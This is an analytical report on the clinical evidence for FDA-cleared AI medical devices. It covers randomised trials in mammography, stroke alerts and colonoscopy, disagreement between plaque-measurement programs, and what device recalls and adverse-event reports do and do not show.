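The most favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of Transpara, the breast program that the FDA had cleared by comparison with a wrist-fracture program. Investigators assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in European screening. In the other group, Transpara marked suspicious findings, and its risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, according to Lund University.

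The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and found between rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The table also includes detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

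| Measure | With Transpara | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using Transpara found more cancers with few extra false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an interim analysis of 80,033 women, doctors called back 2.2% of the Transpara group and 2.0% of the control group.

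The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with Transpara, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a reduction. The upper limit fell just within the 20% non-inferiority margin the investigators had set. They can therefore conclude that replacing many second readings with software didn't make screening much worse.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful reading too, because of how the trial calculated it:

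sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With Transpara, sensitivity was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have reached about 78%. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would ever have made anyone ill.

Screening with Transpara found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, as interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Detecting the harmless ones is called overdiagnosis. The position paper's argument against overdiagnosis is that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Those features are consistent with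 early detection, but also with slow-growing tumours that would have stayed harmless. A better sign of early detection is that the Transpara group had fewer large or locally advanced interval cancers (38 against 48), although the investigators did not test that difference statistically. The published results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

American hospitals can't assume the same gains. The Swedish trial tested a different way of working as well as a program, and much of the saved work came from dropping the second reader. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes a US institution that introduced Transpara in March 2024. The program's output was only advisory, and the radiologist reading the mammogram decided whether to recall the woman.

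The MASAI trial also tested an older version of the software, Transpara 1.7.0, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes. Version 2.1, which the FDA has since cleared, has a changed algorithm and more varied training data, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The newer version may well be better, but the trial did not test it.

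### Stroke alerts and treatment times

Viz.ai's stroke software entered the market as ContaCT after a test on 300 stored scans, and later went through a randomised trial. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) switched on its alerts at four Houston-area hospitals one at a time, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. This "stepped-wedge" design lets investigators compare each hospital before and after the change while allowing for improvements that would have happened anyway.

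All 243 patients had a blocked artery in the brain and underwent thrombectomy, in which doctors remove the clot through a catheter. Before the alerts were introduced, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, treatment began 11.2 minutes sooner with the alerts (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

In Viz.ai's application to the FDA, the alert arrived 51 minutes before the radiologist's call. The two figures come from different hospitals and measure different intervals, but they suggest that a much faster alert may lead to only slightly faster treatment, because staff still have to confirm the finding, assemble a team and move the patient.

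The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the alerts in use could live independently, compared with 32% before, but the adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 had a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, and neither chance alone nor the 11 minutes saved is likely to explain a fall that large. By the estimate in ContaCT's FDA summary, each minute saved adds 4.2 days of healthy life, so the average gain would be about 47 days. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues found no clear reason for the fall in deaths, though the later patients had somewhat fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious brain bleeds.

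The study design has two other limitations. Investigators included only patients who received thrombectomy, so the results exclude anyone whose blockage went unnoticed and untreated. The hospitals also received a group-messaging app with the alerts, so the 11-minute improvement can't be attributed to the alerts alone. Staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see what they were doing.

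*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) studied the Methinks Stroke Suite, a program with European approval, at two Spanish hospitals that send patients elsewhere for thrombectomy. It compared 129 patients transferred before the program was introduced with 136 transferred afterwards. The time from arrival to the transfer request, the main endpoint, hardly changed, but patients who had thrombectomy received it about 31 minutes sooner.

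The likely explanation is that the local hospitals took CT images of the blood vessels in 81% of patients, up from 28%, so fewer patients needed another scan after transfer. A hospital could make that change without AI. The later patients had also arrived sooner after they were last known to be well, and more of them had a large blockage. The statistical adjustment did not cover these differences. Disability after 90 days was the same in both groups.

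Treatment also sped up at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden after the region introduced Brainomix software. The median time from scan to thrombectomy fell from 47 minutes to 35, according to *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, a retrospective study of 970 patients. The study compared treatment before and after the introduction, so other improvements in stroke care may account for part of the change.

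### More polyps, but fewer cancers?

During a colonoscopy, detection software highlights possible polyps on the live video. Most trials measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. This is a reasonable measure because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later. But it becomes misleading if software raises the rate mainly by finding growths that would have stayed harmless.

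The software doesn't always raise the adenoma detection rate. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a randomised trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada that analysed 497 patients. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people in Taiwan, where the participating doctors already found many adenomas. The rate rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people with a positive stool test. The increase came mainly from tiny adenomas, and under US guidelines these patients would then need more frequent colonoscopies.

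Less experienced doctors seem to gain more. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five trials with 3,158 patients and finds that the software raised their adenoma detection. It shows no effect on the detection of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, and none of the trials followed patients to see who developed cancer. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes an earlier meta-analysis that also found no significant gain in detecting advanced adenomas.

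Expert panels disagree about whether doctors should use the software. According to The Hospitalist (2025), the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it, while a panel convened by *The BMJ* recommended against it, even though both used the same evidence review. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly supports the software, expecting a small reduction in cancer and deaths along with more overdiagnosis and more follow-up examinations.

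These positions differ less on the facts than on how to weigh preventing cancer against having more colonoscopies. The American panel used a computer simulation alongside the systematic review, according to *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, 2025). A simulation can estimate how many cancers would be prevented by finding extra adenomas, but the estimate depends on how many of those adenomas would have progressed. Patients could reasonably make different choices depending on whether they dread cancer or another colonoscopy more.

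### Do two programs give the same measurement?

Two programs that do the same job may give the same patient different results. Several companies, including Cleerly and HeartFlow, sell AI software that measures plaque, the fatty and calcified deposits in the heart's arteries, on CT scans. Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, looked for studies that had run different programs on the same patients. They found only small comparisons of the major commercial products, none large enough to test agreement.

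| Programs compared | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' tools, one of them a prototype | 170 patients | Median total plaque volume 67.0 and 50.8 mm³ |
| Three commercial programs | 47 patients | Correlations of 0.55 to 0.68 for non-calcified plaque |
| Two programs | 24 artery segments | Poorer agreement between programs than within one, especially on low-density plaque |
| An AI program and two scanner makers' general software, each against ultrasound from inside the artery | 19 patients | Correlations of 0.85, 0.55 and 0.54 |

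The correlations may overstate how well the programs agree. If one program's volumes were always twice another's, the two would correlate perfectly but disagree about every patient. In the 170-patient study, the average gap between the programs was 45.3 mm³ on conventional CT scanners and 15.0 mm³ on a newer type, so agreement also depended on the scanner.

Disagreement between programs about plaque volume matters when doctors use the measurement to decide treatment. One expert group recommends intensive preventive treatment for patients at or above the 70th percentile of plaque volume for their age and sex. A patient near that threshold could qualify with one program and not with another. A 510(k) clearance does not resolve this, because it often involves no direct comparison between programs.

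Qin and colleagues' evidence is too limited to show how often two cleared products would lead to different treatment. They found no randomised trial that had reported whether treatment guided by AI plaque measurements prevents heart attacks or deaths. TRANSFORM, a randomised trial testing this, is recruiting patients.

### Why better accuracy may not help patients

A detection program helps only if clinicians act on its correct findings, and clinicians who see too many false marks can learn to ignore the correct ones. The most optimistic estimate for early mammography computer-aided detection (CAD) was that it would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Lehman and colleagues calculate that a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find that cancer. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

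Clinicians can also trust the software too much. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to flag certain visible lesions if CAD had left them unmarked. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a radiologist working alone spots 85% of cancers, the software marks 90%, and their misses are unrelated. If the radiologist keeps every cancer she found and accepts every correct mark, together they catch

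1 − (0.15 × 0.10) = 98.5%

But if she drops whatever the software left unmarked and dismisses marks on anything she hadn't noticed herself, they catch only

0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%

The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a standalone test can't distinguish between them. A reader study partly can, but its readers know that investigators are watching and don't have a waiting room full of patients.

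Detecting more real abnormalities may not help patients. Radiologists using early CAD found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 per 1,000 women, against 0.9 without it) but not more invasive cancers (2.9 against 3.0). Ductal carcinoma in situ consists of abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which may never become dangerous. For a woman whose abnormal cells would never have spread, a correct diagnosis can lead to unnecessary surgery.

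The benefit also depends on the care a hospital already provided. A polyp detector helps less when the doctor already finds most adenomas, and a stroke alert can't save much time where a specialist already sees every scan within minutes. A maker can use test cases to measure how well the software recognises disease, but not to find out which step of care is delaying patients.

### How far can these tools stand for the rest?

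The tested devices are not a random sample of AI devices, few of which have been through a trial of this kind. Researchers examined early computer-aided detection (CAD) because it was so widely used. Trials are practical in breast screening and colonoscopy because both involve many people and produce an early result that is easy to count. A company with a weak product has little reason to pay for a trial. The tested devices could therefore perform better or worse than the untested majority.

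The findings apply best to devices that closely resemble those tested. A rival mammography program that sorted scans in the same way might well reduce workload in a European screening service, though each program would need its own check for missed cancers. Results for one polyp detector are a poor guide to another, and Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, analysed the detection trials separately for each system. None of these trials is informative about software that sharpens MRI scans.

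Results from before a device goes on sale don't replace tests in practice. Transpara's original reader study showed only a small gain in accuracy, but the program later did well in a trial of more than 100,000 women. This was partly because Swedish screening used it to decide which mammograms needed a second reader, a use the reader study had not tested.

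## What do recalls of AI devices show?

By November 2024, manufacturers had recalled about one in 16 of the AI devices on the FDA's list. Public records attribute most of these recalls to software or machinery, but seldom show whether the AI itself failed. Devices with no reported clinical study have had more recalls than others. This may be largely because scanners and treatment machines often reach the market without such a study and can break down in ways that no test of the AI would reveal.

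### How a recall works

A recall is a correction or removal of a marketed device that breaks the rules the FDA enforces. Many recalled devices stay in use after a repair or a software update. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 3,934 recalls of all kinds of device in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers found the problem in 96% of them. The FDA found the problem in nearly all the others, and the manufacturers then recalled the devices voluntarily. The FDA can order a recall, but it last did so in 1992.

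A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within 10 working days. FDA staff then assign the recall to a class based on how dangerous the fault is. Class I is the most serious, the reverse of the FDA's classes for devices, where Class I is the lowest risk.

| Recall class | Danger | Example | Share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood-pump catheters that pierced the heart wall | 9% |
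| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Artificial joints in faulty bags, which could make them wear out early | 88% |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing equipment with the wrong expiry date | 3% |

A recall's class only roughly indicates how much harm the device did. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) points out that DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant had a Class II recall but harmed public health far more than a surgical stapler with a Class I recall.

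### Why more recalls can mean better monitoring

Since manufacturers find most faults, a company that investigates every complaint will probably recall more devices than one that ignores them. GAO describes a warming blanket that burned patients' skin. The manufacturer had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for doing so. An FDA investigator discovered the problem during an inspection in 2023. The recall followed in December 2024 and might not have happened without the inspection.

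Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. At any given time after authorisation, PMA devices were 2.7 times as likely as 510(k) devices to have their first recall, although PMA requires much more evidence. PMA devices are inherently riskier, and the FDA more often requires studies of them after approval. Some dangerous products are never recalled, such as Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant that Bayer withdrew without a recall.

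*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices with premarket approval (PMA). Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that serious recalls affected 40.0% of the devices that needed a study after approval and 22.6% of the others. Closer study may have uncovered more faults, or the FDA may have asked for studies of the devices it trusted least, and a recall count can't distinguish between these explanations.

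### Sixty recalled AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. Because one device can have several recalls and one fault can affect several devices, they counted each pairing of a device and a recall number, and found 182.

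Of these pairs, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. Manufacturers attributed 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delayed or lost function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards. The team estimated that 96.6% of devices would have no recall within one year of clearance, 93.5% within three years and 91.8% within five.

At the end of the study, 108 of the pairs (59.3%) were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. GAO found that a similar share of all device recalls from its five-year period, 62%, were ongoing, and FDA officials told GAO that they had too few staff to close recalls on time.

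Lee and colleagues then looked for features that went with having any recall. They used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The others here were medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Two features stood out:

| Feature | Odds ratio for any recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No reported clinical validation | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.7 |
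| Publicly traded manufacturer | 5.9 | 2.4 to 14.6 |

The odds are the number of devices with a recall divided by the number without one, so an odds ratio of 2.8 means these odds were 2.8 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may miss early AI failures and that prospective testing could reduce them.

### Twice as early, not twice as often

Lee and colleagues write that the share of recalls in the first year, 43.4%, was about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. TechTarget reported this as "double the recall rate for all 510(k) devices", and *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* makes the same mistake. The share measures how early recalls came, not how common they were. Suppose one group of 100 devices has two recalls, one of them in the first year, and another group of 100 has 20, five of them in the first year. The early share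 is twice as high in the first group (50% against 25%), but the second group has ten times as many recalls.

AI devices have been recalled at a lower rate than 510(k) devices as a whole. Lin and colleagues found that 40 of the 691 AI devices they studied (5.8%) had been recalled, and Ren and colleagues found that 43 of 903 (4.8%) had been. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall rate of 11.1% for the 48,376 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2023.

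AI devices aren't necessarily safer, because most are newer and have had less time to be recalled. The median device in the comparison by Dhawan and colleagues had been on the market for 9.6 years. Dubin and colleagues estimate that 12.6% of 510(k) devices are recalled within nine years. At a steady rate, that would be about 7% within five years, close to the 8.2% that Lee and colleagues found for AI devices. Radiology devices, which include most AI devices, are recalled more often than those in other specialties. In the study by Dubin and colleagues, 16.1% of radiology devices, with or without AI, had been recalled. On these figures, AI devices are recalled about as often as other devices of the same age, and perhaps less often than other radiology devices.

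AI devices can also have a high share of their recalls in the first year just because the devices are new. If recalls come at a steady rate, devices observed for two years will have half of their recalls in the first year, while devices observed for ten years will have a tenth.

The estimates of recall-free devices avoid this problem because they allow for how long each device has been on sale. They suggest that AI recalls do cluster early. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. It's less clear that other devices follow a different pattern. Lee and colleagues cite Dubin and colleagues for the comparison, but that article plots time to first recall without stating what share of recalls came in the first year.

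### Was the AI at fault?

Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of the 113 recalls in their sample (75.2%) to software. A software fault need not involve the AI, and their examples include programs that started too slowly, lost data or brought up another patient's scan when a doctor wanted to compare two scans. Other recalls concerned a weak battery, a cracked probe handle, a jammed scanner lock and scanner noise loud enough to damage hearing. Only a few of the 40 devices have descriptions that suggest the AI failed, such as "low sensitivity" that delayed diagnosis.

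Five devices account for 61 of the recalls on the list, more than half. One device had 27, for problems that included errors in radiation dose and in positioning. The list gives the same description for two devices, that lubricating grease caused false marks on head scans.

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, which mapped the predicates of devices cleared from 2019 to 2021, also examined recalls and concluded that only a few of them might have affected the AI components.

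*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compares the causes of 162 recalls of AI devices with those of 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices. The recorded causes are based mainly on the manufacturers' own investigations.

| Cause | Recalls of AI devices | Recalls of other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|
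| Any software cause | 46% | 9% |
| Software design | 42% | 7% |
| Design of the device | 8% | 14% |
| Any kind of change, such as a software update | 7% | 5% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 9% |

The large gap in software causes is expected, because every AI device contains software and many other devices don't. Chen and colleagues also found that 39% of recalls of software-related devices in general had a software cause. That comparison group is doubtful too, because they identified it partly by searching the recall records for the word "software". They link the AI recalls to algorithms that keep learning after sale, but their categories don't separate a trained model from the ordinary code around it. The row for changes is more informative about updates, and it shows that only 11 of the 162 recalls had a change as their stated cause, although changes may also have caused some of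 the 37 still under investigation.

Some AI faults may never lead to a recall. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so their data would not include cases where a company quietly retrained a weak model. A low number of recalls of AI components therefore doesn't mean that few models have faults.

### Does missing validation lead to recalls?

A clinical study could prevent some recalls by revealing a fault before a device goes on sale. But a test of how well a program finds tumours would not reveal a mechanical fault such as a jammed lock. If scanners are less likely than other devices to have clinical studies and more likely to be recalled, devices without studies will be recalled more often even if the studies don't prevent any recalls.

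Ren and colleagues provide the figures to test this. Of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware, 29 (12.1%) had a recall, compared with 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). Suppose that hardware was present in 45% of the devices with no reported study and 12% of those with one, and that studies had no effect on recalls. The expected recall rates would then be

no reported study: 0.45 × 12.1% + 0.55 × 2.1% = 6.6%

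reported study: 0.12 × 12.1% + 0.88 × 2.1% = 3.3%

The first rate is twice the second. The 45% and 12% are invented, but they fit the total number of hardware devices, so product type alone could produce much of the association. The real recall rates were 7.5% among devices without a reported study (30 of 398) and 2.6% among devices with one (13 of 505). Lee and colleagues adjusted for specialty but not for hardware, and radiology includes both MRI scanners and programs that run on a hospital computer.

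Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device had hardware, which multiplied the rate of recall by 4.45 (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). Missing information about a clinical study multiplied the rate by 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52), so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still present this as a finding because they counted a factor as harmful if the probability of an increase was at least 80%. For a typical radiology device with hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information was missing.

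This estimate could be too low. The model also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor testing leads to such problems, which then lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of the effect the model is meant to measure. The statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero, to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. The 43 recalled devices are too few to rule out either a modest effect or no effect.

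The measure of validation is weak in both studies because it relies on public documents, which can omit a clinical study. The results also do not favour prospective studies over retrospective ones. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recalls each with prospective validation, 1.9 with retrospective validation and 3.4 with none reported. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, an investigator on the Lee team, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. The vast majority of AI devices that have never been recalled have not undergone clinical trials either.

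Research on high-risk devices without AI is mixed on whether better studies prevent recalls. Mooghali and colleagues found few links between the evidence before approval and later serious recalls. But Class I recalls did vary with study design, affecting 33.3% of devices whose main study had no comparison group and 6.3% of those whose main study had a comparison group treated over the same period.

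Use error was the stated cause of only two of the 162 recalls that Chen and colleagues examined. Ren and colleagues say that problems with how people used the devices were the most common trigger for recalls, but their data don't show this. They counted a device as having a use problem if anyone had reported one, whether or not it led to the recall.

### Why do public companies have more recalls?

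Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the AI devices in the study by Lee and colleagues, but accounted for 91.8% of the recall-device pairs and 98.7% of the recalled units. Dai told Healthcare Brew (2025) that this surprised the investigators, who had expected public companies to manage risk better. They suggest, as a theory for further research, that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly.

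The range of products that publicly traded companies sell is a simpler explanation for their recalls than investor pressure. GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips, all publicly traded, sell scanners as well as software. Large companies also tend to have more customers who can notice a fault and more staff to investigate complaints. Comparing publicly traded and private makers of the same type of product would help separate these explanations from investor pressure.

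Counting pairs exaggerates the pattern further, because a single fault in a family of scanners produces a pair for every model on the list. Lee and colleagues report that 77.7% of recalled devices from established public companies lacked validation, compared with 40% of those from private companies. But 77.7% doesn't match any whole number of devices out of 60 or fewer, so the percentages seem to count pairs, which gives extra weight to products with many recalls. The odds ratios don't have this problem, because they depend on whether a device had any recall.

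### Do recalled predicates predict recalls?

A recalled device can still serve as a predicate, so a fault could pass from one device to the next. Two studies published together in January 2023 examined this for 510(k) devices in general. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The investigators could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44.1%) had cited a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Devices that cited such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices in a matched comparison group (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

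This is a strong association, but it doesn't show that comparison with a faulty device caused the later fault. A company's new infusion pump may share parts with its old one, and would have any defects in those parts whichever route it took to market. The result may also matter less for AI than it appears to. Dubin and colleagues found that only six of 3,565 radiology devices with 510(k) clearance (0.2%) had Class I recalls.

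*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018 and includes Class II recalls. Of these devices, 11.4% were recalled. The risk of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), but fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates. The risk also rose slightly with the number of predicates cited.

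Recall risk was slightly lower for devices whose newest predicate was older, falling by 0.78 points for each standard deviation of age. One possible reason is that there has been more time to find faults in an older predicate. AI devices tend to cite young predicates, so this result gives some reason for concern about them. But the effect is small, and the study covers a period when AI devices were still rare.

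### Can a program predict the next recall?

Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026), in *PROACTIVE-AI*, trained a program to predict which AI devices will be recalled, using features such as the company, the number of predicates and the number of patients in clinical trials. On 261 devices held back for testing, its AUC was 0.961. It identified 10 of the 12 recalled devices and wrongly flagged three others.

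This score is probably too high. The records of recalled devices came from Lee and colleagues and had 82 columns, while those of the other devices had 21. Grasel and colleagues converted both sets to one format and used a language model to fill the gaps, which were mainly in the records of recalled devices. The program may therefore have learned to tell records apart by how they were prepared. Testing it on held-back devices doesn't solve this, because their records went through the same process.

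Grasel and colleagues used the same recalls as the study their result is meant to confirm, so it is not the independent support they describe for the link between clinical validation and recalls. Their program also associates fewer predicates with more recalls, the opposite of what the study of 35,176 devices found. A better test would be to prepare all the records in the same way, train the program on older devices and check whether it can predict recalls of newer ones.

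## What do adverse-event reports about AI devices show?

Adverse-event reports show that some AI devices have given wrong results and that some patients have been harmed in procedures that used them. The reports can't show how often either happens, and they rarely show whether the AI was the cause. Programs that flag strokes or breast cancers on scans rarely appear in the reports, perhaps because a missed finding doesn't look like a malfunction.

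### Who reports, and what a report contains

The FDA collects adverse-event reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Under rules that date from 1995, manufacturers, importers and user facilities such as hospitals must report certain events (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

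Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that may be linked to their device. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Events caused by user mistakes can be reportable, as can those caused by device faults. The normal deadline is 30 days, or five if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

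Each report classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death and describes what happened. It also has fields for details such as the date, the place and the reporter's occupation, which people often leave blank. Babic and colleagues collected 943 reports about AI devices. None gave the event's location, which matters a great deal for AI because a program's accuracy can differ between hospitals. The date was missing from 32% of the reports and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general.

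The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that it redacts them to protect trade secrets, and that they can't establish blame on their own. The number of reports also isn't the number of events, because several reports may describe the same incident and one report can cover many malfunctions. The FDA lets manufacturers of some devices submit malfunctions in grouped summaries, and Ren and colleagues found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for this. MAUDE doesn't record how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of problems from the database alone.

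### How many reports are there?

The published counts cover different devices and periods. Lin and colleagues matched reports to AI devices by FDA submission number, while Ren and colleagues searched for the names of devices and manufacturers. The Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted recent reports about devices on the FDA's list.

| Count | Devices searched | Period of the reports | Result |
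|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Up to 3 November 2024 | 489 events for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 2010 to 2023 | 943 reports: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Up to 31 August 2024 | At least one report for 52 devices |
| Reuters | 1,357 | 2021 to October 2025 | At least 1,401 reports |

Two studies give the share of devices with any report, and their figures are similar, at 5.2% and 5.8%. The total number of reports varies much more, partly because a few products account for most of them. In the data Babic and colleagues collected, 319 reports concern a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes grown from patients' samples, and 275 concern DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. Together these make up 63% of the total, so a search that misses one such product can miss hundreds of reports.

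Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for other devices. Their table of reports by product code contradicts this, because the four codes with the most reports cover only 776 of the 943, or 82%. Reports on AI devices are highly concentrated, but these figures don't show that they are more concentrated than reports on other devices.

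A product with many reports isn't necessarily a bad one. People use a glucose monitor at home, perhaps several times a day, so they have many chances to notice a wrong reading. Its manufacturer may also be unusually careful about reporting. Some reports attribute the problem to the user, including one about a man who had used an expired cartridge of test strips. By contrast, the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

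Lin and colleagues found that devices with adverse-event reports were much more likely to have been recalled (14 of 36) than devices without them (26 of 655). The reports may therefore point to real problems, though a widely used scanner would tend to have more reports and more recalls.

### How many reports concern the AI itself?

Probably only a minority of the reports describe a failure of the AI. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an analysis of 266 events reported to MAUDE over six years. Of these, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithms. Of the 1,401 reports Reuters found, at least 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

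Neither percentage measures how often AI failed. A software fault may be in ordinary code, as it was in many recalls, and a fault in the model may go unidentified in a report with little detail. It's also debatable whether a problem with the data rules out a fault in the AI. If a program gives a confident wrong answer because an image is blurred, the fault lies partly in the image and partly in the program, which should have rejected the image.

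The Macquarie University analysis found that 16% of the events involved harm to a patient. Problems with how people used the device were more common among the harmful events than among the rest. Testing the software alone would miss such problems.

A report's category can also mislead. Both deaths in the data from Babic and colleagues involved users of the Dario glucose monitor. According to one report, the death had nothing to do with the device. In the other, the user's husband said she had many health problems and gave no indication that the device was involved. Lin and colleagues found one death but don't describe the case in their article.

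An adverse-event report from January 2019 describes a patient who got a negative result from HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. The patient later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. After investigating, HeartFlow concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and the software had worked properly. The company still seems to have been right to report an injury, because the rules, as Babic and colleagues describe them, cover user error as well as device faults. Babic and colleagues themselves think "injury" was the wrong category, given HeartFlow's conclusion. Injury reports should not all be counted as failures of the AI, since some may involve user error instead.

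Manufacturers investigate most complaints about their own products, and outsiders usually can't check their conclusions. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, and said no patient was harmed. It declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

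Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, "wrongly labels fetal structures". It didn't mention any harm to a patient, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report didn't indicate a safety problem. The complaint is at least clearly about the AI, since the program is designed to label fetal structures.

### Why a missed diagnosis may leave no report

Diagnostic software can miss a disease while working as its maker intended. In its test for the FDA, ContaCT missed about 12% of the blocked brain arteries. A miss in a hospital is consistent with the performance the FDA accepted, and staff may see no malfunction to report.

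The same difficulty arises with software that gives a probability. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program hasn't necessarily failed, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high. Nobody could discover this from a single patient, and MAUDE collects reports about single events.

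A decline in accuracy can go unreported for the same reason. Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients a year with a certain disease, and a change of scanner lowers a program's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The program now misses 40 patients instead of 20, but each extra miss looks just like the ones staff already expected. The hospital could detect the drop by comparing the program's results with the final diagnoses for all 200 patients, because the margin of error would be only about 5.5 points either way.

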